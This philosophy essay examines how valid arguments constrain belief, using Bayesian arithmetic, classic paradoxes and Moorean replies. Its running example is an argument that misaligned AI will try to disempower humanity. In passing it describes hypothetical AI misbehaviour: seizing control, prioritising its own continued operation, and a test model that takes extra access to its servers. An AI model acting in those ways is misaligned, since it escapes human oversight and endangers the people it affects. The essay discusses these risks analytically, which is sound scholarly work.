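# Accepting an argument's logic while withholding belief in its conclusion

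## What a valid argument does and does not oblige you to believe

People sometimes find no flaw in an argument and still don't believe its conclusion. Philosophers have long studied this stance in connection with paradoxes. It also appears in debates about catastrophic risk, especially the risk that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. A listener may accept the reasoning and still think disaster is unlikely. Some people doubt a premise, distrust their own judgment of arguments in the field, or suspect a mistake that nobody has spotted yet. Others object to long chains of steps, or to letting a tiny probability of an enormous loss decide what to do. Knowing what someone commits to by accepting an argument's logic helps in judging which of these reasons are good and how far each should change a person's opinion.

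### Validity, soundness and words that shift

An argument consists of some premises and a conclusion that someone draws from them. A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, rested a forecast of disaster on four substantive premises and a conditional that ties them to the conclusion. A shortened version runs:

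1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it by then, they will, and some of what they build will be misaligned: it will have goals that its designers did not intend.
3. If they build misaligned AI with that capability, it will try to disempower humanity by 2100.
4. If AI with that capability tries, it will succeed by 2100.

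Therefore AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

The argument is valid, so anyone who grants all four premises but denies the conclusion contradicts herself. But it would still be valid if "toasters" replaced "AI", so its validity is no reason to believe any of the premises, which need separate support. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* defends the first premise by citing the speed of progress and the level that AI systems have already reached. It cites incentives and coordination problems to support the claim that people will build such systems.

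Arguments in ordinary debate are rarely this tidy. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. One chain, which four speakers gave, is roughly that AI systems gain advanced autonomy or escape human control, then become hostile, then destroy humanity. The first step does not guarantee the second. A listener who objects that the conclusion does not follow is right, but the speaker can add a premise ("systems that escape human control become hostile"), and then they are arguing about whether that premise is true.

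A subtler failure occurs when a word changes meaning between premises. The forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* suggests that a standard argument for existential risk from AI may have this flaw, because its two premises seem to use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.

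The word "misaligned" can cause the same problem in the four lines above. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the usual definitions share only the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. Inferring disempowerment requires a much stronger sense, such as an agent that gives far too little weight to the badness of human disempowerment. Line 2 is easy to accept in the weak sense, but line 3 is then hard to accept. The strong sense makes line 3 easier to accept and line 2 harder. Someone who accepts line 2 in the weak sense and line 3 in the strong sense has not accepted anything that entails the conclusion. She is right not to believe it on that basis, even if she cannot say what is wrong with the argument.

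### Degrees of belief and how evidence changes them

The discussion so far has treated belief as all or nothing, which is too crude for risks. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, imagines a patient whose disease has one known treatment, with a 40% success rate and no ill effects. The patient does not believe that the treatment will work, but has every reason to take it. The patient's credence explains the choice. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Similarly, a person with a 10% credence that a catastrophe will happen can disbelieve in it, in the ordinary sense of the word, even though 10% may be plenty to act on.

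Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* lists these as axioms: no probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of possibilities that exclude one another add up. The probability of A given B, or conditional probability, is the share of B's probability in which A is also true:

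P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

Bayes' rule follows from this definition. If H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, a person's credence in H before she takes the evidence E into account, and P(H | E) is the credence she should have once she has learned E. The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), which is how many times more probable E is if H is true than if H is false.

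In an invented example, someone gives line 3 a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Researchers then test a misaligned model by giving it the chance to take extra access to its own servers, and it does. If she thinks this result is four times as likely when line 3 is true as when it is false, her odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. If she thinks the result is equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence should stay at 20%, however alarming the test looked.

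### Which belief to give up

Bayes' rule covers the arrival of new evidence. A valid argument need not provide any, and may only show how claims already under consideration are related. By modus ponens, for example, "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q". The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that logical principles like this one are about what implies what, and are not instructions to believe q. Reasoning is a procedure for changing one's view, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. If q is absurd given everything else a person believes, she should give up either p or "if p then q".

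Philosophers have since tried to say how logic constrains belief, given this point. One family of proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* amounts to a rule against believing all the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion. A person can comply by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise, and the argument's validity doesn't determine which. The rule is most plausible for arguments whose validity the person recognises, since nobody can be at fault for missing a consequence whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the universe.

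On Niko Kolodny's view, discussed in the same entry, the evidence should settle the choice. If a person's beliefs clash, at least one of them was already out of line with her evidence, and her task is to find it. Restoring harmony for its own sake would be a fetish for "psychic tidiness". So someone may reasonably treat the argument as a case against one of its premises if she has strong separate grounds against the conclusion, but not if she merely finds the conclusion unpleasant.

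Harman went further and held that even "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions. A person who discovers a contradiction among her beliefs may lack the time or ability to work out the best repair. Harman thought she should then sometimes put up with the contradiction while keeping it fairly isolated, and that most ordinary people should treat many paradoxical arguments this way. This advice suits a puzzle about heaps of sand better than an argument about what governments or laboratories should do next, because a belief that bears on a decision is hard to isolate.

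### How much doubt a conclusion can inherit

With credences in place of flat beliefs, the ban on combinations turns into arithmetic. Call one minus a claim's probability its uncertainty. Ernest Adams, who worked out a logic for uncertain premises, built on a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces to Patrick Suppes in 1966: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. In symbols,

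u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

Edgington's proof starts with an argument that has a single premise. If A entails C, then C is true in every case where A is true, so C is at least as probable as A. An argument with many premises becomes an argument with one premise if we join them all with "and". The remaining step is to find the lowest probability "A and B" can have. Picture a matchbox of length 1 with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise inside. Their lengths total 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit. The lengths stand for the probabilities of A and B, and the overlap stands for the probability that both are true. So if A is 90% probable and B is 80% probable, "A and B" is at least 70% probable. Its uncertainty is at most 30%, the sum of the premises' uncertainties of 10% and 20%. The same step can be repeated for each further premise.

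A valid argument with ten premises, each 95% probable, guarantees its conclusion a probability of only 50%, because the ten 5% chances of error can add up to 50%. This worst case requires that no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they are always either all true or all false, it is 95%. With twenty premises at 95%, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

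A short argument with well-supported premises leaves much less room to doubt its conclusion. If four premises are each 95% likely, the conclusion must be at least 80% likely. A person who holds the four lines about AI at 95% each and the conclusion at 2% is therefore incoherent. By the theorem, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 98%, but they add up to only 20%. If she spread the missing doubt evenly, her confidence in each line would fall to about 75%.

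Even that is too generous in practice, because of the word "if". The theorem treats "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so a person who is nearly sure that nobody will ever be able to build such AI must count line 2 as nearly certain. Most people asked about line 2 would instead give a conditional probability, the probability that the AI gets built given that it can be. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, left such conditionals out of their results and remarked that products of probabilities can then replace sums of uncertainties. For the AI argument, a person can give line 1 a probability, give each later line a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply them, as Joseph Carlsmith does in his six-premise argument. For the product to be as low as 2%, four equal probabilities would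 have to be about 38% each, which is much more doubt than "I can't find much wrong with any of it" suggests.

All these figures are lower limits, because the theorem leaves out the probability that C is true even though some premise is false. Refuting line 3, for example, rules out only one route to catastrophe. People might still use AI to create new and highly lethal pathogens, a route that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) presents alongside misalignment and that doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Refuting an argument therefore seldom justifies believing the opposite of its conclusion.

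The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether the conclusion needs every premise. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the full list of answers, but one wrong answer could make it false. "At least 600 are Democrats" would still be true if a couple of dozen answers were wrong. Some of the reasoning about AI is like this second case. *Examining Popular Arguments* gives two grounds for expecting dangerous goals: people find it difficult to specify exactly what they want from an AI, and an AI would probably prioritize its own continued operation, whatever its ultimate purpose. If either ground is enough alone, a critic has to refute both.

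None of this holds if the argument is invalid. Edgington compares two cases. In the first, if Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, then Mary is at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. The second case has the same probabilities, but for matches in a tennis tournament. Here a person can consistently give Mary no chance of beating Sue, since it is possible for Mary to beat John, John to beat Sue, and Sue to beat Mary.

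### Lotteries and prefaces

Two well-known paradoxes arise because small chances of error add up over many beliefs. Henry Kyburg described the first in 1961, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* presents it with a lottery of 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If 99% is enough for belief, a person may believe of every ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which she knows is false. In the second, D. C. Makinson's preface paradox (1965), an author has checked and believes every statement in her book, but her experience of authors, herself included, leads her to believe that the book also contains a mistake.

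For anyone who thinks in credences, neither the lottery paradox nor the preface paradox is very puzzling. A hundred doubts of 1% sum to 100%, so the lottery premises don't guarantee their conclusion any probability above zero. Those who want to keep all-or-nothing belief have to give something up. Kyburg gave up the principle that if it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe them all together. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, similarly concludes that joining conclusions is unreliable in such settings, and allows that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

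So believing each premise need not mean believing what the premises jointly entail. But it would be a mistake to use this against the four lines about AI, because the paradoxes need either a great many premises or individually doubtful ones. If four premises are each 99% probable, the conclusion they entail is at least 96% probable.

### Three states that look alike

Three people may all say "I follow the argument, but I don't believe it" and mean quite different things.

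Anna doubts a premise. She can identify it and assign it a probability, and her position is not paradoxical. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) presents an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It describes four ways in which one or the other could fail. Scientific barriers might stop progress. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that prevent them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable those whose goals do not. If the list is complete and Anna gives the conclusion a probability of 2%, she has to divide the other 98% among these four. Trying to do this is a good test of whether she really doubts a premise or only assumes that she must.

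Ben has looked for a flaw in the argument and found none. Every line seems probable to him and the step to the conclusion seems right, but he still thinks the conclusion is false. His situation closely fits R. M. Sainsbury's definition of a paradox, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "an apparently unacceptable conclusion derived by apparently acceptable reasoning from apparently acceptable premises". Ben's credences are incoherent as they stand. He can resolve this by saying that something he cannot identify is worse than it looks, perhaps a premise, a word with two meanings, or a rule of inference. Doubting a rule of inference is not far-fetched. L. E. J. Brouwer came to regard the proof of his own fixed-point theorem as dubious because he had philosophical doubts about principles of logic that others took for granted. Doubt about an argument's validity adds to the total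 uncertainty just as doubt about another premise would, so Ben's position can be coherent. But it requires a good deal of that doubt, and he needs some reason for it other than the argument itself.

Clara agrees. She says 30% when asked for a probability and can defend it, but the conclusion does not feel true to her and she lives as if it were false. Her case loosely resembles that of Lewis Carroll's tortoise, whose story Harman retells. The tortoise accepts A, B, and that if A and B are true then Z is true. He also accepts every further logical principle Achilles puts to him, but never concludes Z. Harman grants the usual moral, that premises are not enough and one also needs a readiness to draw the conclusion. Clara does draw it, at least out loud, but she lacks whatever normally makes a conclusion affect what a person expects and chooses.

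Clara's credence may not really be 30%. For Edgington, we ascribe beliefs mainly to explain and justify what people do. If Clara plans her career and savings exactly as someone with a credence of 1% would, there is a case for saying that she believes 1% and that 30% is the result of a calculation. The case is not conclusive, since she may see nothing useful to do about the risk. But the difference matters to anyone who hopes to change her mind. Evidence about line 3 could move Anna, if that is the line she doubts, and a careful outside check of the argument could move Ben. Clara already accepts the premises as much as she is going to, so more support for them may not change her view. A vivid event might, even if she learned nothing new about the premises from it.

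## Rejecting a conclusion without finding the mistake

If Ben already knew a good deal that counts against the conclusion, he has the outside reason he needs. He can then infer that because the conclusion is false, some premise is false too, even if he can't say which.

### Moore's reply to the sceptic

The philosopher G. E. Moore is the best-known user of this move. *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925) begins with a list of truisms that Moore claimed to know with certainty, such as that he had a living human body that was born in the past. Sceptics argue that nobody knows such things. They say that if certain premises are true, you do not know that you have a hand, and that those premises are true. Moore accepted the first claim but replied that he did know he had a hand, so at least one of the premises was false. This Moorean reversal assumes that his having a hand is more certain than any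 premise a sceptic could bring against it.

Moore sometimes suspected a particular premise. Jeremy Fantl recounts in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that Moore was "inclined to think" that Bertrand Russell's argument for scepticism went wrong in assuming that nothing based on analogy or induction is certain knowledge. But Moore did not much care where the argument failed, and his reversal of it would have worked just as well if he had been wrong about that assumption.

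Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, states the general principle that the more credible the claim an argument attacks, the less credible it is that the argument is sound. If a theory implies that nobody knows whether cows are sometimes slaughtered for food, Kelly's Moorean concludes that the theory is false and sees no need to say more. Some philosophers think this gives ordinary opinion too much weight. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against the assumption that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones, and Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's earlier critique of scepticism fails. A Moorean reversal is only as good as the confidence behind it, so the source of that confidence is important.

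### Gaunilo's island

A critic with no strong view of the conclusion can still show that the same reasoning would prove something absurd. In the eleventh century Anselm argued in the *Proslogium* that God must exist. He described God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and reasoned that anyone who hears this description understands it, so the being exists at least in that person's understanding. He also held that existing in reality as well is greater than existing only in the understanding. If the being existed only in the understanding, we could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the description, so the being must also exist in reality.

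Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered in *In Behalf of the Fool* with a story about a lost island, richer and more excellent than every other land. The hearer understands this description too. Existing in reality is more excellent than existing in the understanding alone, so the island must exist, because otherwise any real country would be more excellent than it. Gaunilo did not know who would be the greater fool, the person who accepted this proof or the person who offered it.

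If the two arguments are parallel, and the premises about the island are as good as Anselm's, then both arguments contain a mistake, though the island example doesn't show where. Gaunilo offered a separate diagnosis, that Anselm must prove this greatest being exists before inferring anything from its greatness. A reader can reject that diagnosis and still think the island example damages Anselm's argument.

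The parody also establishes less than a Moorean reversal would. Gaunilo was confident that no such island exists, but he wasn't arguing that God doesn't exist. Anselm remarks in his reply that his critic is a Catholic speaking on the fool's behalf. Someone who accepts the parody should go back to the credence in God's existence she had before hearing the proof.

The natural defence against a parody is to show that it differs from the original argument. Anselm promised to find the lost island for anyone who could apply his reasoning to anything other than the greatest conceivable being. *Gaunilo (fl. 11th century)*, an encyclopedia entry, criticises Anselm for repeatedly asserting that the island example fails without explaining why. That is a little harsh, because Anselm's reply does hold that anything which exists in some places and not in others can be conceived not to exist at all, and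 that the greatest conceivable being cannot. An island exists in a particular place, so on this view the argument doesn't apply to it. Whether or not this difference is good enough, it bears on one of the argument's steps, as a reply to a parody should. A critic who parodies a forecast of catastrophe would need a case in which the same reasoning predicted a disaster that is known not to have happened. The forecaster would then have to find a difference between the cases that matters to a premise.

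### What noticing an entailment does to credences

A calculation shows how much prior confidence can limit an argument's effect on someone's beliefs. Suppose a woman gives an argument's premises, taken together, a credence of 60% and its conclusion a credence of 5%. She hasn't noticed that the premises entail the conclusion, so she treats the two as independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives her credence in each of the four combinations of true or false premises and conclusion. When she notices the entailment, she rules out the combination of true premises and a false conclusion, then scales up the other three so that they add up to 100%.

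| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Premises true, conclusion true | 3% | 7.0% |
| Premises true, conclusion false | 57% | 0% |
| Premises false, conclusion true | 2% | 4.7% |
| Premises false, conclusion false | 38% | 88.4% |

The argument raises her credence in the conclusion only from 5% to about 12%, but it lowers her credence in the premises from 60% to about 7%.

If p is her initial credence in the premises and c her initial credence in the conclusion, accepting the entailment multiplies the odds of the conclusion by 1/(1 − p) and the odds of the premises by c. Here the conclusion's odds rise 2.5 times, from 1:19 to 2.5:19. With premises at 90%, they would rise tenfold, and the conclusion would reach about 34%. If she had started with the conclusion at one in a million, as she might with an ingenious proof that nothing moves, premises at 60% would raise it only to about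 2.5 in a million.

She can also be nearly sure that a mistake exists without having much idea where it is. Suppose the 60% came from four independent premises at 88% each. After the update, each premise is still about 72% likely, although she is 93% sure that at least one is false. If asked which premise she rejects, she could truthfully answer that she thinks each is probably true.

The assumption of independence matters little, because the same procedure puts the conclusion between 11% and 12.5% no matter how she related the premises and conclusion beforehand. It matters more that she judged the premises on their own evidence and had not already counted the argument when she settled on 5%. If she had, the update would count it twice. The calculation also assumes she is sure that the premises entail the conclusion. If she is only 80% sure, and would keep her original credences if the entailment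 failed, her credence in the conclusion ends up at about 10%.

The last assumption is that she was no more likely to come across the argument in one of the three surviving combinations than in another. To stay at exactly 5%, she has to deny this and hold that she was two and a half times as likely to meet such an argument if the premises and conclusion were both false as she was if the conclusion was true. People do produce clever arguments for false conclusions, but she would need them to be better at it, or keener, than people arguing for true ones. Without some reason to believe that, she should move above 5%, though perhaps not by much.

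Textbook probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a coherent person would have given the impossible combination a probability of 0 from the start and could never learn that one claim entails another. In the 1960s the philosopher Ian Hacking argued for a more realistic theory, in which people can learn logical facts much as they learn other facts. Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, applied the idea to a puzzle about science. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, yet the oddity supported the theory even though nobody had learned anything new about Mercury. Garber's answer was that scientists had learned that the theory implies the old observation. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no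 approach of this type can solve the puzzle and that the standard theory already has a solution. The calculation above needs much less than Garber's solution did. It assumes only that people have credences before they see everything that follows from them, and that they drop a combination when they discover it is impossible.

### Fantl's defence of dismissing arguments

Fantl argues that a person can still know something after meeting an argument against it that she cannot fault. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for someone who has spent time with it, finds each step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about where it might go wrong. Such a person dismisses the argument closed-mindedly if she stays fully confident that its conclusion is false and her confidence doesn't depend on ever finding the flaw.

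People can obviously sometimes know that a conclusion is false without finding the mistake in the argument for it. A person who can't spot the division by zero in a trick proof that 1 = 0 still knows that 1 is not 0, and someone at a magic show knows that the rabbit did not spring into existence inside the hat. Hardly anyone believes these conclusions, so Fantl turns to a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer has no idea how the prints got there, but he remembers the killing and still knows that he did it. The evidence would convince many people that he is innocent, but they lack his memory. Fantl sets out to cover the harder cases, in which an argument would convince many people even if they had all the evidence of the person who rejects it.

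The defence begins with someone who knows a controversial claim in a field where she has no special training. Clever people have an interest in arguing against the claim, and many of them use methods she can't reliably assess, so there could easily be an argument on their side that she would find flawless. If she knows the claim despite this, meeting such an argument should not surprise her, and it will often leave her knowledge intact. Fantl's slogan is that "unsurprising arguments are often impotent". Similarly, when Sam in *The Lord of the Rings* sees his home under attack in a magic mirror and wants to turn back, Galadriel points out that he already knew evil things might be happening there. Fantl adds that controversies often have apparently flawless arguments on both sides. Since at most one side's conclusion is true, many of those arguments must be misleading.

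Fantl also quotes a passage in which Kelly asks what best explains a person's failure to find a flaw in an argument. Either there is no flaw or she isn't good enough to find it. If her own limits explain the failure better, she should keep her view, and doing so looks almost modest because it rests on recognizing those limits.

In the worked case, Fantl's point is a reason to doubt the 60% joint credence in the premises. A person can find every premise compelling and still give them a low joint credence, because she knows that she also finds false premises compelling in this field. If her joint credence is 20%, noticing the entailment raises her credence in the conclusion only from 5% to about 6%. This reason for doubt weakens as she learns more, since an expert has more reason to be surprised when she cannot fault an argument in her own field. On this view, an amateur may sometimes ignore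 an argument that should worry a specialist.

The defence also has limits. It applies to people who know that the conclusion is false, and Fantl claims only that their knowledge sometimes survives. It may not survive if they only just know. Nathan Ballantyne, whose work Fantl discusses, is more pessimistic. He imagines someone who thought hard about an economic question fifteen years ago and now searches for recent work on it. She finds thousands of results she hasn't read, some of which clearly challenge her view, but her old reasoning still seems right to her. Ballantyne thinks that rational belief rarely survives such a discovery when the matter is controversial. Fantl is more hopeful and gives the example of people who know that vaccines do not cause autism without having read the literature claiming that they do. Their knowledge, however, depends on a great deal of research by other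 people. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance is hardly claiming to know that it won't happen. She can still doubt the argument for it, but she can't use Fantl's defence to justify that doubt.

### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke devised a paradox in which knowing something seems to justify ignoring any evidence against it. Suppose a woman knows that Tom stole a book. Then any evidence that he did not is evidence for something false, so she knows it is misleading. Surely she should disregard evidence she knows to be misleading. It seems to follow that she can decide today to disregard whatever anyone later says in Tom's defence. Rodrigo Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, defines dogmatism as the view that knowing something makes such a decision rational. Few people want to accept that view, and the paradox is a problem for anyone who dismisses an argument because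 she knows its conclusion to be false.

The usual solution, which Fantl quotes from Gilbert Harman, is that knowledge can be lost. The woman may know today that any evidence for Tom's innocence would be misleading. If a witness later says that Tom was in another town, she may stop knowing that he stole the book, and so stop knowing that the testimony is misleading. Fantl thinks this is compatible with dismissing some arguments. Evidence for Tom's innocence can destroy her knowledge because she had no reason to think that it could easily turn up, but an argument that she fully expected to exist often can't do this.

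A person can say "I expected there to be arguments like this" every time she meets one, and so keep her credence fixed for ever. Suppose the woman in the worked case, who moved from 5% to 12%, meets a second argument for the same conclusion, with separate premises that she again puts at 60%. The odds go up another 2.5 times, so she should be at about 25%. A third such argument takes her to about 45%. If she returns to 5% after each one because the conclusion is so unlikely, she has become a dogmatist without ever deciding to ignore anything. Real arguments for one conclusion usually share premises, so three of them seldom raise the odds as much as three independent ones would. But she should decide how much to discount them by looking at what they share.

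Another check is to ask what would lower her credence. If she updates by Bayes' rule, today's credence is the average of the credences she may have after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her credence is 5%, and she sees a 20% chance that a test with two possible results will raise it to 20%. Then the other result has to lower it to 1.25%, because 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 5%. If she has decided that no result will raise her credence, she can't let any result lower it either.

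### When a low prior has been earned

Everything so far depends on how confident a person already was before hearing the argument. Moore's confidence in his hand rested on everything he had ever seen or done with it. The murderer has his memory of the crime, and the person who trusts vaccines has research behind her. In each case, the evidence would very probably have been different if the belief were false. Such evidence justifies giving a conclusion a low prior, but a conclusion can seem just as absurd to someone who has no such evidence.

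Suppose a town lies below a dam whose reservoir has never been full, and an engineer argues that the dam will break when it fills. The townspeople have lived there safely for fifty years and find the idea ridiculous. But those years would have been just as safe if the engineer were right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and they are no evidence against the argument. If the reservoir had filled thirty times without trouble, the townspeople would have strong evidence against the engineer and their certainty would be justified, even if it felt no different.

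Claims about unprecedented events are often like the first town. No computer has ever disempowered humanity, but for nearly all of that time no computer could have, so the record is little evidence of what would happen if one could. A person may have better grounds for a low credence, such as relevantly similar warnings that came to nothing or evidence about how AI systems behave. She should be able to state those grounds without mentioning the premises of the argument she is resisting. If her 5% comes from doubting that people will ever build AI systems that could disempower humanity, she is doubting a premise, and she should defend that doubt as an objection to the premise instead of using it a second time as a reason to reject the argument.

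Fantl is willing to count the feeling that something is obvious as a source of knowledge, partly because it may draw on a lifetime of experience that the person could not list. That is plausible for the feeling that things move, because people see things move all the time. But the feeling that civilisation will carry on much as before can draw only on experience of the years in which it did. Kelly admits that common sense has a mixed record, since whole societies once took for granted false beliefs about the shape of the earth and the relative intelligence of races. But Kelly thinks that a "Hard Core" of common sense stays the same across ages and cultures, including the belief that many people have lived on the earth. Moorean replies work best in defence of beliefs like that one, which do not include beliefs about what technology will or won't do over the next few decades.

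Kelly also describes how a theory can overcome even a tiny prior, by correctly predicting something that hardly anyone expects. Someone with no sympathy for the theory can check whether the prediction came true, and if it did, she has to take the theory seriously by her own earlier standards. Kelly thinks that speculative metaphysics can't gain support this way, because a philosopher who denies that chairs exist does not predict that anyone will wake up without a place to sit. The engineer's theory can. Suppose a resident gives it a 1% chance of being true, and it implies that water will seep through the east wall when the reservoir is two-thirds full. She thinks there is only a 2% chance of that if the theory is wrong. If the wall does leak at that level, her credence should rise to about 34%, well before the reservoir is full.

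## When a convincing argument is weak evidence

Some people aren't persuaded by a good argument even when they have no special evidence against its conclusion. They think they are poor judges of arguments in that field, so they treat finding one convincing as only weak evidence that its conclusion is true. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the best-known case for this attitude in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

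### Velikovsky and his rivals

A friend of Alexander's had complained that most people lack the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander agreed, but a few hours later decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea. He could make most uneducated people look foolish on most topics, and experts could do the same to him. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos*, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The rebuttals to the rebuttals were just as convincing, and this went on for several more rounds.

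Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky when he read other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, and their theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor's tsunamis all at once. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now brings him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and not change his mind. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, and says it is the correct Bayesian response because, if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no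 evidence of whether it is true.

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and gives up on it only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should give up on theirs much more often. He considers doctors sensible to ignore exciting new studies, because so many turn out to be wrong. A clever engineer who has never been misled by an argument may hear a good case for terrorism and become a terrorist. But Alexander is glad that some people never learn to distrust their reasoning, since only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. He also admits that this distrust protects whatever a person's circle already believes, and that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird.

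Reading the rival crackpots was a good test because it didn't require Alexander to know the right answer. At most one of four incompatible theories is true, so a reader who finds all four convincing has been wrong at least three times. Anyone can try this in a field that worries them. But the result applies only to that reader in that field. Someone fooled by Velikovsky has learned little about how well he judges arguments about software.

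Alexander overstates his conclusion when he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. Evidence that favors neither side leaves a credence unchanged, and his credence in the other person's view need not have been zero.

### Putting a number on it

Suppose that, in some field, a woman finds arguments for true conclusions convincing 90% of the time and arguments for false ones convincing 60% of the time. When an argument convinces her, the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. If her prior was 1%, her odds go from 1:99 to 1.5:99, and her credence rises to only about 1.5%. She can honestly call the argument convincing even though it barely changed her mind.

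She learns more from an argument that fails to convince her. That happens 10% of the time when the conclusion is true and 40% of the time when it is false, so her odds fall to a quarter of what they were and her credence drops from 1% to about 0.25%. An expert differs from her mainly in being harder to fool. If arguments for true conclusions still convince the expert 90% of the time, but arguments for false ones do so only 5% of the time, a convincing argument multiplies the expert's odds by 18 and raises the same 1% prior to about 15%.

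Twelve convincing arguments, each with a ratio of 1.5, would take her from 1% to over 50% if they were independent, but her mistakes in judging them are probably not independent. A single gap in her background knowledge may make her fall for all twelve. After the fifth or sixth, she should start to wonder whether any argument in this field would fail to convince her.

All this assumes she learns only how convincing she finds the argument. Often she also learns facts she can check. The resident below the dam may be unable to judge the engineer's equations, but she can see whether the east wall leaks when the reservoir is two-thirds full. If it does, she has no reason to ignore the leak just because she distrusts her own sense of what is convincing.

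### Advocates who choose their arguments

Advocates try out several arguments and use the one that works best, so a listener seldom hears one chosen at random. Suppose each argument has a 30% chance of convincing the listener if the conclusion is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the arguments succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n arguments would convince her is 1 − 0.7ⁿ for a true conclusion and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for a false one.

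| Drafts to choose from | Best one convinces, if true | Best one convinces, if false | Likelihood ratio | A 1% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 | 1.0% |

The listener judges any single draft equally well in every row. Only the number of drafts the advocate can choose from changes, and with fifty drafts, her being convinced is almost no evidence for the conclusion. This can happen even when the advocate is honest, because people repeat the arguments that impressed them, so an argument that reaches a stranger has usually been selected over many others.

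The same selection makes a bad argument very informative. If an advocate picks the best of twenty drafts, that draft is about 150 times as likely to be weak when the conclusion is false as when it is true. So when a well-funded group has argued for something for years and its best case is still poor, a listener has good reason to lower her confidence in the conclusion, however little she knows about the subject.

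The ratio is exactly 1 only if an advocate can argue as convincingly for falsehoods as for truths. Truths usually have some advantage, because more real evidence supports them and invented evidence may not survive a check. The ratio can also be below 1. For example, an unusually polished pitch for a guaranteed 30% return may be more common among frauds than among honest investments. Experiments with chatbots provide some of the best evidence of how large truth's advantage is in practice.

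### Chatbots that argue for a living

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, talked with an AI model about one of them, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues and used 19 models, each instructed to persuade the person. The strongest standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 percentage points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the experiment that followed people up, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

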